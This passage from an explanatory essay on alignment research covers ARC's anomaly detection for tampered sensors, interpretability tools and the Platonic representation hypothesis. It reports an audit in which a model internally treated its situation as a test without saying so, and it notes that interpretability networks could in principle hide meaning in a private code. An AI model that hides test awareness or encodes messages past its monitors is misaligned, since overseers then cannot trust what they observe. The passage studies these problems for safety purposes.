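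| A berry grown from a synthesised strawberry genome | No | Sequencing and synthesis brought the genes together |
| A strawberry that a robot picked in a field | Yes | The properties have their usual origin and lasted through the journey |
| A strawberry smashed on the way and rebuilt | No | The rebuilding restored the properties |

A photograph in front of the webcam should fail for much the same reason as the imitation.

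These verdicts depend on where a thing's properties came from. Q Home's search depends on how the thing behaves, so it would accept an atomic copy of a strawberry, which behaves exactly like a strawberry. ARC first thought that rejecting the copy was a mistake, then decided it was correct. An AI asked to transport someone should not kill them and build a perfect replica at the destination. But someone who just wants to eat would presumably be happy with the copied strawberry.

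ARC has worked through this example by hand, but has no general method for finding such arguments in a large network. The approach also tends to flag too many cases as anomalies. The original argument includes how gliders first appear, so the method would flag a glider that came from a *glider gun*, a pattern that produces a stream of gliders. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, which would be the glider rather than the gun, but isn't sure this will work. If robots have never picked strawberries before, handling the robot-picked strawberry correctly depends on the same fix.

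A more general problem is that every new case has some feature that was rare in training. One can split the argument about gliders into cases with that feature and cases without it, then drop the first part. The remaining part still explains the training data but not the new case, so the method would flag every new case. ARC hopes to forbid such splits when the feature plays no part in the argument.

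A shared-structure constraint could make the arguments easier to find. One step in ARC's account of strawberries is that the properties of objects often stay the same over time. A model with a lasting variable for each object would contain this step explicitly, while deriving it from a model of individual atoms would take a long argument. ARC's method could in turn give Q Home's search a way to detect that a familiar image has an unfamiliar cause, which it currently lacks.

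### Reading a network after training

Researchers can already identify some concepts in large trained networks. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview of the field, describes early hopes for a complete map of a network's concepts. Concepts often correspond to combinations of neurons, so researchers used a second network, such as Anthropic's, to separate them. By 2025, different teams had produced different maps of the same network. A feature that seemed to represent "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. The maps were also generally no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

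*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading their output. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that work on tools for translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

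One of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One network turns a list of numbers from inside a language model into a written description, and a second network reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both networks for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative over training in all three models the researchers tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods.

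This is close to what a designer would want to know about a tampered camera, since the model contained relevant information missing from its output. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In principle, the two networks could use "strawberry" as a private code for something else, as long as the second network decoded it correctly. Both start as copies of the language model, which probably helps words keep their ordinary meanings.

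The *Jacobian lens* reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers by estimating how small changes there would affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar internal states, fits a separate estimate to each group and largely discards groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning.

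Such tools may make the shared-structure constraint unnecessary for finding everyday concepts in an AI built on a language model, because the model learned from text in which people use the word "strawberry" for the fruit. The constraint would be more useful for a world model trained only on video, which has no words to start from. Designers could also combine the two by constraining the model during training and using the tools to read it afterwards. Limiting the orbit model to two past positions made the force much easier for a probe to read, which offers some support for this approach.

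### Do different learners find the same concepts?

All of these methods would be easier to use if capable models ended up with similar concepts even without constraints. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, in 2024. They found that more capable models arrange data in more similar ways, even when one model learns from images and another from text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from the way researchers measured it. The study compared how vision models arranged 1,024 pictures with how language models arranged the matching texts. Larger networks can score higher by chance, because they represent each item with more numbers and have more layers in which researchers can look for a match. The team estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs, then corrected for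 it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether each item had the same ten nearest neighbours in both models.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement on a larger scale too. The study linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items to link, but the trend flattened when the test also required the links to have similar lengths. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but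 finds no consensus on what models are converging towards.

The models in these studies may be converging on the human record of the world, because they learned from photographs and text that people produced, mostly about things of human size. An AI that learned from measurements of molecules might learn different concepts. There is some reason to expect this, since physicists use different concepts at different scales, and even the temperature of a gas depends on a choice about which details to ignore. This criticism matters less for strawberries, which are human-sized and common in human data, than for concepts a more advanced AI might discover.

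A more direct limitation for the strawberry problem is that the image tests only use photographs of strawberries. Two models can represent exactly the same photographs as similar without either having a separate variable for the fruit. To test for such a variable, researchers would have to compare the models on scenes that distinguish the fruit from its picture, such as a table with a strawberry on it and a webcam with a photograph over the lens.
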